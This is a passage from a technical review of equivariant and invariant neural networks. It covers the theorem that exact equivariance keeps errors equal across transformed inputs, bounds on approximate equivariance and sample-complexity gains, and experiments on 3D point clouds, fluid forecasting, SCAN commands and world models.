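| Data augmentation | No | Little per step, but the network has to learn the invariance | The transformations, and how labels change |
| Penalty on the equivariance error | No | Extra runs on transformed inputs, and choosing β | The transformations, and how outputs change; no labels |
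| Penalty on distance from equivariant weights | No | Solving for the allowed weights, and choosing or tuning λ | The generators, and how the features in each layer transform |
| Equivariant path plus penalised free path | No, unless the free path is removed after training | About twice as many weights | An equivariant design, and how strongly to penalise the free path |
| Relaxed weight sharing | No | Several filters in place of one | The group, the number of filters and the strength of the penalty |
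| Layers with an adjustable bound | Only if the cut-off removes every pattern that the transformation affects | A decomposition before training | The generators, how inputs and outputs transform, and the cut-off |

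## What does an exact invariance guarantee outside the training distribution?

Under a transformation shift, an equivariant network's errors on the transformed inputs are exactly the same size as its errors on the originals. Wang and Santos-Escriche and colleagues each prove a version of this result, and the proof takes only three lines.

### The equal-error theorem

Let f* be the true function, f the network and ℓ(a, b) the loss for predicting a when the answer is b. The theorem assumes that, for every input x and every transformation g in the group:

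- f*(gx) = g f*(x), so the true answer transforms along with the input;
- f(gx) = g f(x), so the prediction does too;
- ℓ(ga, gb) = ℓ(a, b), so transforming the prediction and the answer together leaves the loss unchanged.

We apply the assumptions one at a time, starting with the network's equivariance:

ℓ(f(gx), f*(gx)) = ℓ(g f(x), f*(gx))

= ℓ(g f(x), g f*(x))

= ℓ(f(x), f*(x)).

For example, suppose the true force on an atom is (3, 4) and the network predicts (3, 3), an error of length 1. After an anticlockwise quarter turn, the true force is (−4, 3). An equivariant network must predict (−3, 3), so its error again has length 1.

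The assumption about the loss always holds when the answer is invariant, as with an energy or a class label, because g then leaves a and b unchanged. For forces, it depends on how we measure error. Rotation preserves the length of the error but not the sum of the absolute errors in each coordinate. For an error of (1, 0), a rotation of 45 degrees increases this sum from 1 to about 1.41. Some transformations also change the length. For example, doubling all the velocities in a fluid also doubles the error in predicting them, and only the relative error stays the same.

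The proof works for any weights, so the equality holds before, during and after training, even if the network predicts poorly. The proof also applies to each input separately, so g can vary from input to input. One test molecule may be rotated by 10 degrees and the next by 200, or an adversary may choose each rotation. Each molecule's loss stays the same, and so does the average.

Differentiating the equality with respect to the weights shows that an example (x, y) and its transformed copy (gx, gy) change an equivariant network's weights in the same way, as *Incorporating Symmetry into Deep Dynamics Models for Improved Generalization* (Wang, Walters and Yu, 2020) proves. The network therefore learns nothing from transformed copies that it wouldn't learn from the originals. If it fits a training example perfectly, it is also correct on every transformed copy of that example.

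For an unconstrained model, such a guarantee holds only close to the training data. If the model is correct on the training inputs and its error grows by at most L per unit of distance from them, the error is certain to stay below ε only within a distance of ε/L. With L = 2 and ε = 0.1, that distance is 0.05. Turning a picture on its side can change almost every pixel, which can move it much farther than that from the original.

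Wang also proves a converse in a companion paper, *Certified World Models* (2026). If a model f has the same error at x and gx for every equivariant true function, then f must itself be equivariant. The proof assumes that every transformation except the identity moves x. Then, for any value c, some equivariant function equals c at x and gc at gx. Choosing c = f(x) makes the error at x zero, so the error at gx is also zero, which means that f(gx) = g f(x). An unconstrained model can still have equal errors for one particular true function. If the true value is always 0, a model that predicts 1 at x and −1 at gx has equal errors without being invariant.

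### When the network is only approximately equivariant

If only the network's equivariance is approximate, the error can change, but by a limited amount. Santos-Escriche and colleagues assume that changing a prediction changes the loss by at most L times the size of the change. For any network f and transformation g, they then prove that

error on transformed data ≤ error on original data + L × average of ‖f(gx) − g f(x)‖.

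This holds because replacing f(gx) with g f(x) in the loss on a transformed input changes the loss by at most L times the distance between the two. The new loss is ℓ(g f(x), gy), which equals ℓ(f(x), y) by the assumption about the loss.

For absolute errors in energy, L = 1. Suppose two molecules have true energies of 100 and 200. The network predicts 120 and 180 in their original orientation, so its average error is 20. After a rotation, it predicts 128 and 182. The predictions moved by 8 and 2, so the average equivariance error is 5, and the average error on the rotated molecules can be at most 25. The actual errors are 28 and 18, which average 23. This is below the bound because the second prediction moved towards the true value. The same argument in reverse shows that the average could not have fallen below 15.

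Squared error has no such constant L unless the outputs are limited in size. Increasing an error by 1 adds 3 to the squared error if the error was 1, but 201 if it was 100. The average can also hide rare failures, since an average equivariance error of 5 could come from an error of 500 on one molecule in a hundred and zero on the rest.

In a simpler version for classification, the error rate on transformed inputs is at most the original error rate plus the fraction of inputs on which the transformation changes the network's answer. Rotation raised the error rate of Mourdoukoutas and colleagues' digit network from 1.0% to 52.8%. If both test sets contain the same digits, rotation therefore changed the network's answer on at least 51.8% of them.

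One can measure the equivariance error on unlabelled inputs from a new setting. Santos-Escriche and colleagues also bound this error by the loss on augmented copies plus a multiple of the ordinary error. The bound adds little, because the loss on augmented copies already directly estimates the error on transformed data.

### Where the premises can fail

The true function may not have the symmetry built into the network. Suppose a network predicts where a ball lands from the velocity of the throw, and a steady wind carries every ball 2 metres east. The network has learned from northward throws and fits them perfectly, so it predicts that one throw lands 30 metres north and 2 metres east. If it is equivariant under rotation about the vertical axis, it must predict that the same throw made southwards lands 30 metres south and 2 metres west. The ball actually lands 2 metres east, so the error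 is 4 metres. When error means distance, a broken symmetry can add at most ‖f*(gx) − g f*(x)‖ to the error on the original throw x, where f* is the true function and g is the rotation, and in this example that bound is 4 metres.

We could restore the symmetry by adding the wind to the input, because turning the throw and the wind together also turns the landing point. But a half turn would then change a northward throw into a southward throw in the opposite wind, so a southward throw in the original wind is not in the orbit of any training example. The shift is therefore no longer one of the symmetry's transformations, and the theorem does not apply to it.

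The same problem arises when several objects interact. If the objects do not affect each other, we can rotate each one separately and its prediction rotates with it. Once they collide, only a rotation of the whole scene is a symmetry. Wang notes that the guarantee then covers only such rotations, and the network has to learn from data how different arrangements of the objects behave.

The theorem also doesn't cover changes in how often different orbits occur. Suppose an equivariant network has an error of 1 on small molecules and 10 on large ones. Its average error is 1.9 on a test set where 90% of the molecules are small, and 9.1 on one where 90% are large. The error is almost five times as large on the second test set, even if every molecule in it shares an orbit with one that could have appeared in training.

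The code may also fail to implement the symmetry, and training is one possible cause. In the two-by-two image layer of the previous section, training adjusts only a, b, c and d, and no setting of these breaks the symmetry. Training could break it if the program stored all 16 weights and only started them with equal values in each set. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, rescales the update to each weight separately, which can make equal weights unequal. In a small test with noisy labels, Wang found that a matrix that started out equivariant drifted by 0.015 under Adam and 0.005 under ordinary stochastic gradient descent. A layer that stored only the free weights did not drift.

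An experiment by Santos-Escriche and colleagues probably contains a failure of this kind. They trained a group-convolutional network, which they describe as invariant to quarter turns, on digits rotated by between −90 and 90 degrees, then tested it on all the other angles. Each test angle is a training angle plus a half turn, which maps the pixel grid exactly onto itself, so the theorem implies that an invariant network would be equally accurate on both sets of angles. The network classified only 55.6% of the test digits correctly, about the same as an ordinary convolutional network (55.2%), although the same design reached 96.8% when both training and test covered all angles. Most likely, the network was not invariant to half turns. A single final layer that treats positions differently would be enough to break the invariance.

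Wang therefore treats equal measured errors as a check on the code, not as independent evidence for the theorem. As with the constraints on the weights, checking the generators is enough, so six checks cover all 64 combinations of six independent reflections. But if each generator has a small equivariance error, these errors can add up when many generators are combined.

Even when every premise holds, the theorem guarantees only that errors are equal, and they can still be large. For example, an unconstrained model with an error of 5 on upright inputs and 8 on rotated ones would be more accurate on both than an equivariant model with an error of 10 on each. In one of Wang's tests, the equivariant model's error was 0.43 in every orientation, where 1 is the error from predicting that nothing will change.

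### Predictions over many steps

A world model predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. To predict further ahead, it uses each prediction as the next input. If a single step F with action a satisfies F(gx, ga) = g F(x, a), then any number of steps is equivariant too, just as a stack of equivariant layers is. If the real environment has the same symmetry, transforming the starting state and actions by g also transforms the real state after T steps by g. The error after T steps is therefore the same on the whole orbit, though it may still grow with T. Wang's networks compress each observation into a list of numbers and then predict the next list, so for the errors to be equal, the transformations must act on these lists without changing the distances between them.

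*Certified World Models* also examines what happens when each step is only approximately equivariant. Suppose a step adds an equivariance error of at most ζ and multiplies any existing discrepancy by at most r. After T steps the discrepancy is at most

ζ(1 + r + r² + … + r^(T−1)).

With ζ = 0.001, the total after ten steps stays below 0.002 if r = 1/2, reaches 0.01 if r = 1, and can reach 1.02 if r = 2. The case r = 2 resembles a chaotic system, and making ζ ten times smaller delays the same discrepancy by only about 3.3 steps. Rounding errors also matter in this case. Even if the design is exactly equivariant, the bound passes 1 after 24 steps with ζ = 10⁻⁷, which is roughly the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic.

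Equal errors also make it easier to state how far ahead a model can be trusted. Suppose tests in one orientation show that a model's predictions stay accurate for a given number of steps from 90% of starting states. If an unconstrained model reaches 90% in each of four orientations, we can guarantee success in all four for only 60% of starting states, because it may fail from different states in each orientation. From any given starting state, an exactly equivariant model succeeds in all four or in none, so the figure remains 90%. *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026) proves this for whole orbits, using calibration data from only one region of each orbit.

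### Why a controller must share the symmetry

A robot can use a world model to choose its actions. A planner proposes sequences of actions, the model predicts where each leads, and the robot carries out the start of the best one before planning again. If the model is equivariant and the whole task is rotated, each rotated plan scores the same as the original plan did. But the robot will still behave differently if the planner does not propose the rotated plans.

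Limits on a robot's actions can break rotational symmetry. Suppose the planner allows any movement whose two coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The robot can then move a distance of 1.41 diagonally but only 1 along an axis, so turning the task by 45 degrees changes which movements are possible. Limiting the length of the movement to 1 removes the difference. If the planner searches by proposing random movements, those proposals must rotate with the task too.

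Under these conditions, Wang proves that rotating the task rotates the robot's whole path. The planner picks the rotated action, which moves the environment to the rotated next state, and the same happens at every later step. The cost of the task must also be invariant, and rounding must not change the choice between two nearly equal plans. In a simulated pushing task, a planner with the square limit produced final angles that differed by up to 34 degrees between orientations of the same task, although the model was exactly equivariant.

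### When only a set of possible transformations is known

*Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (Montasser, Shao and Abbe, 2024) assumes a set of transformations that leave the correct yes-or-no label unchanged. It does not require a group or a network that obeys it, both of which we have assumed so far. The transformations need not have inverses, so covering part of an image is allowed. The learner sees only untransformed data and looks for one function that works well under every transformation in the set.

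Their learning rule applies each transformation to the training data, notes a candidate function's largest error rate, and picks the function for which this is smallest. The number of examples it needs depends on a VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a set of functions can label in every possible way. Here the relevant functions are all the combinations h(T(x)), which first apply a transformation T and then a candidate h. If their VC dimension is d, a number of examples proportional to

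(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen function's worst error rate under any transformation is then within ε of the best that any candidate can achieve. The proof shows that, with this many examples, the error rate in training is close to the true one for every pair of h and T at once.

For some sets of transformations, d is much larger than the VC dimension of the candidates alone, and any rule that has to pick one of the candidates needs correspondingly more data. Linear transformations add nothing to d if the network's first layer can be any matrix W, because the network computes WTx from the transformed input, and WT is another matrix that the first layer could have used. Montasser and colleagues list convolutional networks among their examples, but convolutional filters restrict W, so this argument does not cover them directly. For large networks, d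 is often bigger than the number of training examples, and the bound then gives no useful number.

If some candidate is correct under every transformation, ordinary training on all the transformed copies is enough. Otherwise, augmentation may not minimise the worst-case error, because it minimises the average error across transformations. Suppose that, of two candidates, one has no errors under nine transformations and a 50% error rate under a tenth, while the other has a 6% error rate under all ten. Augmentation selects the first, whose average is 5%, and minimising the worst-case error selects the second. For a finite set of transformations, Montasser and colleagues achieve the worst-case goal by retraining repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the transformations with high error. With four transformations and ε = 0.1, their guarantee requires about 1,100 rounds.

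Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022) prove in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* that augmentation can reduce in-distribution accuracy even when the labels are invariant, if no candidate fits both the originals and the copies. For example, one candidate might label every upright picture correctly and every upside-down one wrongly, while another makes 10% errors on both. Augmentation with upside-down copies selects the second, which raises the error on upright pictures from 0 to 10% but lowers it on upside-down ones from 100% to 10%.

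The worst-case rule works badly if the set contains a transformation under which every candidate has a high error rate. In an example from Montasser and colleagues, one function has error rates of 1%, 1% and 49% under three transformations, and another has 49% under all three. Both have a worst case of 49%, so the rule may return the second function. An alternative rule chooses the function that has a low training error under the most transformations. With enough data, if some candidate has a true error rate of at most ε/3 under k transformations, the chosen function has a true error rate of at most 3ε under at least k transformations.

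Neither rule can establish that a transformation preserves the label, because both copy each label to the transformed inputs, and a flexible network may fit the copies even if they are wrong. The theory has also had little empirical testing. In the one experiment that Montasser and colleagues report, the transformations reorder the entries of each input, and the inputs are drawn uniformly from all combinations of +1 and −1. Reordering does not change that distribution, so the test is in-distribution.

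Such guarantees can extend to changes of background if the set of transformations is rich enough. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, assume that the answer depends only on some causal feature of the input, such as an animal's shape, plus independent noise. Suppose the designer knows every transformation that leaves this feature unchanged, and only one function minimises the worst-case loss over the transformed data. That function then also has the lowest possible worst-case loss over all environments with the same causal mechanism, even though the training data come from one environment. A suitable smaller set is enough, but it must still link inputs that share the causal feature. For example, it needs a transformation that replaces the background to link a horse on grass with the same horse in a desert.

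## How much training data can an invariance save?

The equal-error theorem does not limit how large a network's errors are. A known invariance can also make them smaller, because it rules out some functions, so training needs fewer examples to find a good one. All the results in this section are in-distribution, except those in the last part.

### The invariant part and the remainder

Take any predictor f, however it was trained, and let f_avg be the invariant function that results from averaging f over the group. The remainder, r(x) = f(x) − f_avg(x), averages to zero over each orbit. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, prove that if the right answer is invariant and all transformed versions of an input are equally likely, then

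error of f = error of f_avg + average of r(x)²,

where the error is the expected squared error. Removing the remainder lowers the error by exactly the remainder's average squared size.

To see why, let e be the difference between f_avg and the right answer. This e is the same everywhere on an orbit. The error of f at x is e + r(x), and its square is e² + 2e r(x) + r(x)². Averaging over the orbit removes the middle term, because r averages to zero.

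For example, suppose an orbit contains two inputs, both with the right answer 10, and f predicts 10 and 14. Its squared errors are 0 and 16, which average 8. The averaged predictor gives 12 for both, so its squared error is 4. The differences between f and the averaged predictor are −2 and 2, and their mean square accounts for the other 4. But if the first input makes up 90% of the data, the middle term no longer cancels, and averaging raises the mean squared error from 1.6 to 4.

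Earlier analyses mostly compared upper bounds on the error, so they left open whether ordinary training would find an invariant function anyway. The split shows that, under its assumptions, averaging improves every predictor that is not already invariant on the inputs that occur, though the improvement may be small. A network that always outputs zero does not improve, because it has no remainder for averaging to remove.

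Averaging over k random transformations, instead of the whole group, reduces the expected squared remainder to 1/k of its original value. Four transformations therefore halve its typical size, however large the group is. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Test-Time Symmetrization*, prove a stronger result, in which one random set of transformations works for every model at once and the size of the set grows only with the logarithm of the group size. Ten atoms have 3,628,800 possible orders, and their bound implies that a random set of about 560 is enough, with 99% probability, to halve the remainder of every possible model.

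### The linear case

For linear models, one can calculate the whole saving. Suppose a building has five rooms with four temperature sensors each, and the right answer is a weighted sum of the 20 readings plus random noise with variance s². If swapping sensors within a room does not change the answer, the four weights in each room must be equal. The model then has d = 20 features but only d0 = 5 free weights.

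Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, compare ordinary least squares, which fits all d weights, with a fit restricted to invariant weights. With n training examples, the expected squared distance from the true function is

s²d/(n − d − 1) for the ordinary fit, and s²d0/(n − d0 − 1) for the invariant one.

The theorem requires normally distributed inputs, no feature that is an exact linear combination of the others, and n greater than d + 1. With 50 examples, the invariance reduces the error from (20/29) s² ≈ 0.69 s² to (5/44) s² ≈ 0.11 s². The ordinary fit would need 197 examples to reach the same error, about four times as many. As n grows, this ratio approaches d/d0, which is 4 here.

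Fitting all 20 weights and averaging afterwards gives (5/29) s², or about 0.17 s², if all transformed versions are equally likely. Averaging removes the remainder, but the five numbers left are less accurate than if the fit had estimated only those five.

The benefit is much larger when data are scarce. With 22 examples, the error is 20 s² for the ordinary fit and 0.31 s² for the invariant one. With fewer examples than features, the invariance helps even without noise. Given 10 noiseless examples and independent readings of equal variance, the smallest-weight fit has an error equal to 50% of the variance of the right answers. Elesedy and Zaidi's formula implies that averaging lowers this to 32%, while an invariant fit has only five weights, which the examples determine exactly. However, Lawrence and colleagues show that with noisy data the invariant fit's error grows very large when n is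 close to d0, even if all transformed versions are equally likely.

### Why the saving can differ from the size of the group

Invariance to rearranging the sensors within their rooms reduces the training data needed by a factor of only about four, although there are 24⁵, or nearly eight million, possible rearrangements. This is far below the factor of |G| given by a common rule of thumb for a group of |G| transformations, which counts each example as |G| examples.

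The saving depends on what fraction of the candidate functions is invariant. For the sensors, it is 5 out of 20. As the candidates get more complicated, the fraction approaches 1/|G|. For example, three interchangeable inputs have six possible orders, so |G| = 6. At degree 1 there are three products (x1, x2 and x3) and one invariant combination, their sum, which gives a fraction of one third. At degree 10 there are 66 products and 14 invariant combinations, or 21%. At degree 100 the fraction is 17.2%, close to one sixth.

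Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, use this kind of counting to analyse kernel methods. A kernel method predicts from a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training inputs, and its invariant version averages each similarity over the group. Very wide neural networks behave like kernel methods under some conditions, but ordinary networks need not. Bietti and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of input dimensions, the saving approaches a factor of |G| as the training set grows. The saving is smaller for small training sets, because they only determine the simpler functions, and a larger fraction of those may be invariant.

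Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, extend the result to continuous groups. Their error bound is proportional to

(s²V/n)^(a/(a + D/2)),

where a measures the smoothness of the true function, D is the dimension of the space of orbits, and V is its volume. A finite group leaves D unchanged and divides V by |G|, so n examples are worth n|G|. A continuous group also reduces D. A cloud of m points in space has 3m coordinates, and invariance under rotations and shifts leaves 3m − 6. For ten points and a = 20, reducing the error tenfold takes about 56 times as much data without this invariance and 40 times as much with it. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove that no method can improve on the bound for the hardest functions, except by a constant factor.

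The answer is different when the number of input dimensions, d, is very large and the number of examples grows as a power of d. For this case, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) prove in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models* that an invariance reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of d^α, where roughly 1 in d^α of the polynomials of each degree is invariant. Their theorems cover α up to 1. For shifts of a row of d pixels that wraps round at the end, α = 1, so the factor is d, the size of the group. For horizontal shifts of a square image with d pixels, the factor is only √d. For signals built from d waves that can shift by any amount, the group is infinite but the factor is still d.

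Mei and colleagues tested the prediction on synthetic shift-invariant polynomials with d = 30. For a cubic polynomial, the ordinary kernel needed on the order of d³, or 27,000, examples, while the invariant kernel needed on the order of d², or 900. When they randomly shifted handwritten digits in both the training and test sets, the invariant kernel again matched the ordinary kernel's error with far fewer examples.

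They found that averaging an ordinary kernel's output after training hardly helps in this setting, because most of the kernel's error comes from parts of the true function that it has not learned at all. Averaging cannot supply those parts. Training the ordinary kernel on every transformed copy of the data gives exactly the same predictor as the invariant kernel, but takes more computation.

A similar limit applies when estimating how the values of a random function at different points vary together. *Equivariance, Curvature and Symmetry in Functional Covariance Estimation* (2026) shows that the variance can fall by at most a factor equal to the group size, and that reaching this maximum requires uncorrelated errors at the different points of an orbit. For example, if the errors of four equally noisy estimates have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the estimates reduces the variance by a factor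 of 1.6, not 4.

### An experiment with small networks

*Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) tested the factor-of-|G| prediction on ordinary neural networks with 1,185 weights. The inputs are points in a flat ring, and the label is positive where cos(nθ) > 0, forming n petals. Rotation by 360/n degrees leaves every label unchanged, so the group has n members. Training and test points are spread evenly round the same ring, so the test is in-distribution and all rotated versions of a point are equally likely.

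The invariant model averages a network's output over the n rotated copies of a point. A "wrong-group" control does the same with rotations 0.7 times as large. With four petals, for example, the copies are 63 degrees apart instead of 90, so two of the four copies of a point in the middle of a petal have the opposite label. The table gives the smallest training set size at which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy. Adly tried sizes from 50 to 6,400, doubling each time.

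| Petals (n) | Invariant model | Unconstrained model | Wrong-group control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 800 |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | Not reached |

With twelve petals, the saving is a factor of 16, while the theory predicts 12. Because the task itself gets harder as n grows, Adly measured how the ratio between the two models changes. Each doubling of n multiplied the saving by about 2.4 (2^1.28), compared with a predicted factor of 2.

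This number is very uncertain. In a smaller replication with new random seeds, the saving at twelve petals was only a factor of two, from 3,200 examples to 1,600, and the exponent was 0.47 instead of 1.28. An interval for the exponent that allows for variation between runs extends from −0.63 to 1.72, which includes zero, meaning no growth in the saving. A further run with more closely spaced training sizes was inconclusive. In the replication, the exponent also fell from 0.96 to 0.14 when the target accuracy rose from 70% to 85%. Adly chose the relative measure after seeing the first results and describes the study as exploratory.

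The controls give clearer evidence about where the saving comes from. With three to eight petals, the wrong-group control needed at least four times as much data as the unconstrained model, and with twelve it never reached the target, so averaging over rotations does not help in itself. The right rotations do better than the wrong ones, and this result is statistically firm, but the interval for the trend of the wrong-group control relative to the unconstrained model includes zero. A general penalty on large weights did not reproduce the saving either, and with eight or twelve petals the penalised network never reached the target.

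Another control averaged the outputs over the right rotations during training but used a single copy of each point at test time. In the main experiment, it never reached 80% accuracy with three or more petals. When Adly also averaged the outputs at test time in the replication, the control matched the invariant model exactly throughout training because the two were then the same computation. Adly calls this control "augmentation", but ordinary augmentation compares the output for each copy with the label separately. The control was trained by comparing only the average with the label, so its failure does not show that ordinary augmentation would fail.

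The invariance saves training data but not computation. The invariant model processes n copies of each example, so if it needs n times fewer examples, training takes about the same amount of computation.

### Which results assume equally likely transformations

The split into an invariant part and a remainder requires all transformed versions of an input to be equally likely. Bietti and colleagues and Mei and colleagues also assume this, since their inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. In some of Mei and colleagues' results, the inputs are instead spread evenly over all combinations of +1 and −1. Tahmasebi and Jegelka prove their results for evenly spread inputs but state that the results also hold for other inputs.

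The assumption is needed for averaging an ordinary linear fit after training, but not for the formula for the invariant linear fit. Lawrence and colleagues show that without the assumption, averaging can make the error much larger. A later section covers symmetry-biased data in more detail.

Zhu, An and Huang (2021), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective*, avoid the assumption by looking at the training set. They define N as the smallest number of its n examples from which the transformations can produce all the others. Their bound on the gap between training and test error contains a term proportional to √(N/n). No two images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, are rotated copies of each other, so for rotations N = n and the bound shows no benefit. Zhu and colleagues therefore extend it to models whose outputs change slowly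 with the input, for which near-copies also count. In their in-distribution tests on images, transformations with a smaller N tended to give a smaller gap. This suggests that an invariance saves little data in-distribution if it links few of the inputs that occur.

### Why a lower in-distribution error matters elsewhere

By the equal-error theorem, an invariant model has the same error across each orbit, so its error under a transformation shift equals its in-distribution error. If more efficient learning halves the model's error on the original inputs, it also halves the error on every transformed version of them.

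The linear formula shows how this works when some transformed versions are rare. The true answer is again x1 + x2, with noise of variance s², but x2 now varies slightly instead of always being zero. The two features are independent and normally distributed, with variances 1 and 0.01. With 50 examples, the expected error is 0.043 s² for an ordinary linear fit and 0.021 s² for one with equal weights, so the invariance roughly halves the error.

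If the test inputs have x1 and x2 swapped, the invariant fit's error stays at 0.021 s². The ordinary fit's error rises to 2.1 s², because its poorly determined second weight now multiplies the feature that varies most. The invariance reduces the error by a factor of about 100 on the swapped inputs, compared with only a factor of two in distribution.

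## What happens when test inputs are transformed versions of training inputs?

In the example of the two swapped features, the invariance halved the error on inputs from the training distribution but reduced it about a hundredfold on the swapped inputs. Experimenters can look for the same contrast in real networks by training on one range of orientations, speeds or words and testing on another. They usually make the new test inputs by transforming held-out examples, so they know the right answers.

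### 3D shapes that are always upright in training

*Vector Neurons* (2021) reports a test of this kind on ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 computer models of objects in 40 categories. The networks receive each object as a point cloud. In training, the objects are rotated by random angles about the vertical axis, so they always stand upright. The test objects either stand upright too, which makes the test in-distribution, or have any orientation, which makes it a transformation shift. A third condition uses all rotations in both training and test, so it is also in-distribution. For an ordinary network, this condition measures what augmentation can achieve.

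The equivariant networks are versions of PointNet and DGCNN, two standard designs for point clouds, that use three-dimensional vectors as hidden features. Instead of the gates described earlier, they use a nonlinearity that computes a direction k for each vector q from the same features. If q has a negative component along k, the network removes that component. With k = (1, 0, 0), for example, the vector (−1, 2, 0) becomes (0, 2, 0). Both q and k rotate with the object, so the result does too.

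| Accuracy (%) | Trained upright, tested upright | Trained upright, tested at any rotation | Trained and tested at any rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 85.9 | 19.6 | 74.7 |
| PointNet with vector features | 77.5 | 77.5 | 77.2 |
| DGCNN | 90.3 | 33.8 | 88.6 |
| DGCNN with vector features | 89.5 | 89.5 | 90.2 |

Tilting the test objects lowers the ordinary DGCNN's accuracy by 56.5 percentage points but doesn't change the vector version's, as the equal-error theorem implies. Some other networks designed to handle rotations did lose accuracy in the same comparison. One of them, a spherical convolutional network, fell from 88.9% to 76.7%, so it cannot have been exactly invariant in practice.

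Training on all rotations closes most of the gap for DGCNN, which then reaches 88.6%, compared with 90.2% for its vector version. The vector version of PointNet is equally accurate in every orientation, but on upright objects its accuracy is 8.4 points lower than that of the ordinary PointNet.

Augmentation left a larger gap between the ordinary and vector networks in two harder tasks. The first was labelling the parts of an object, scored by the percentage overlap between predicted and true parts. The ordinary DGCNN scored 49.3 after upright training and 78.6 after training on all rotations, while the vector version scored 81.4 after either. The second was reconstructing a surface from 300 noisy points. An ordinary network scored 71.4 on objects in their standard pose, 30.9 when the test objects were rotated, and 58.2 when the training objects were rotated as well. The vector version scored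 about 69 on rotated test objects, whether or not the training objects were rotated. The comparison with augmentation is less fair in this second task, because each training object kept one random pose throughout training instead of getting a new one at each step.

The reconstruction network has an encoder that summarises the points and a decoder that produces the surface. Making only the decoder invariant raised the score on unfamiliar rotations from 30.9 to just 31.0, because the ordinary encoder had already broken the symmetry and the decoder could not restore it.

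### Fluid flows

Wang and colleagues forecast Rayleigh–Bénard convection, the turbulent motion of a fluid heated from below. They built separate networks for four symmetries of the equations of motion: adding the same velocity everywhere, multiplying all velocities by a factor, rotating the flow, and rescaling space, time and velocity together.

Wang and colleagues prove that if every layer of a convolutional network is equivariant to adding the same velocity everywhere, the network can compute only a linear function plus a constant. They therefore subtract the average from each small patch before the convolution and add it back afterwards. To handle scaled velocities, they divide each patch by its range (its largest value minus its smallest) and multiply the output by that range.

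All the networks had similar errors on untransformed test data, about 0.7 in the units below, but their errors differed widely on transformed data. The rotation results in the table come from U-Net and the others from ResNet, both common image networks. The augmented networks learned from a training set three times as large, with random transformations of the relevant kind.

| Change to the test data | Ordinary network | With augmentation | Equivariant network |
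|---|---|---|---|
| Same velocity added everywhere | 2.94 | 1.10 | 0.71 |
| Velocities multiplied by 0 to 2 | 4.30 | 1.54 | 0.67 |
| Quarter turns | 2.78 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Rescaling by 0.2 to 2 | 1.96 | 1.01 | 0.85 |

The networks respect the rotation and rescaling symmetries only approximately. The ResNets' measured equivariance error is zero for the first two changes, but it is a fifth of the ordinary network's for rotation and a third for rescaling. The prediction errors are consistent with this. The ResNet built for added velocities has an error of 0.71 with or without that change, while the error of the ResNet built for rescaling rises from 0.70 to 0.85 when the flows are rescaled. The layers of the rescaling ResNet combine only seven scales, from one third to three, and some test flows lie outside that range.

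Wang and colleagues also trained and tested ResNets on randomly transformed flows. In this in-distribution test, the equivariant networks still had 34% lower error on average than the ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network may lack the capacity to learn both the symmetry and the fluid's behaviour.

The tests on ocean currents used data from later dates or another ocean region, rather than transformed copies of the training data. The rotation-equivariant ResNet again did better than the ordinary one. On later dates, its error in predicting how energy is spread across large and small eddies was 0.43, compared with 0.83 for the ordinary ResNet.

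### Commands with a new verb

The transformations need not be geometric. In SCAN, an artificial task, a network translates commands into actions, so "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In one version, "jump" appears in the training data only by itself, while other verbs also appear with modifiers such as "twice". The test contains commands such as "jump twice".

Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues, in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language*, treat this as a transformation shift. Let g exchange "walk" with "jump" in commands and WALK with JUMP in actions. "Jump twice" is then in the orbit of "walk twice", and an equivariant translator f must give

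f(jump twice) = f(g(walk twice)) = g f(walk twice) = g(WALK WALK) = JUMP JUMP.

If the network translates "walk twice" correctly, it must also translate "jump twice" correctly. This requires the designer to supply a lot of knowledge, namely that the verbs are interchangeable and which action goes with which verb. The training example in which "jump" appears alone is then unnecessary, because it follows from the one for "walk".

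How far such a network can extrapolate depends on the size of its orbits. If the same exchange applies to the whole command, "walk and walk" can become "jump and jump" but never "jump and walk". With four verbs, the orbit of "walk and walk" then contains four commands. If the verbs in the two positions could change separately, it would contain 16, and its size would grow exponentially with the number of verb positions. *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (2022) proposes a design with these larger orbits. It first decides which word each action comes from, regardless of the particular verb, and then translates the words. Neither design is guaranteed to generalise to commands longer than those in training, because exchanging words does not lengthen a command.

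### Predicting and controlling motion

Wang trained small world models on a limited range of orientations, such as a quarter of the circle, and tested them on the rest. In a simulated task where a robot pushes a block, an ordinary network's one-step error was 12.7 times as large in the worst new orientation as in the familiar ones. For moving clouds of points in three dimensions, the factor was 17.2. Both figures are medians over five training runs. The equivariant models' factor was 1.00 in every run, although they had one-seventh to one-quarter as many weights as the ordinary networks.

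The ordinary networks in this comparison were trained without augmentation. When training included rotated copies covering the whole group, their factor fell to between 1.06 and 1.46. The large factors therefore measure the harm from ignoring a known symmetry altogether, and give little evidence about whether to build the symmetry in or use augmentation.

Wang also separated the prediction errors in the pushing task by the quantity predicted. On a scale where 1 is the error from predicting no change, the ordinary network's error for the robot's position rose from 0.002 to 0.09, which is still small. Its error for the block's rotation rose from 0.77 to 2.33. The robot's position changes almost linearly with the commanded movement, and a linear rule fitted in one orientation can still work in another. The block's response is not linear, so training in one range of orientations does not determine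 how the block will respond in others.

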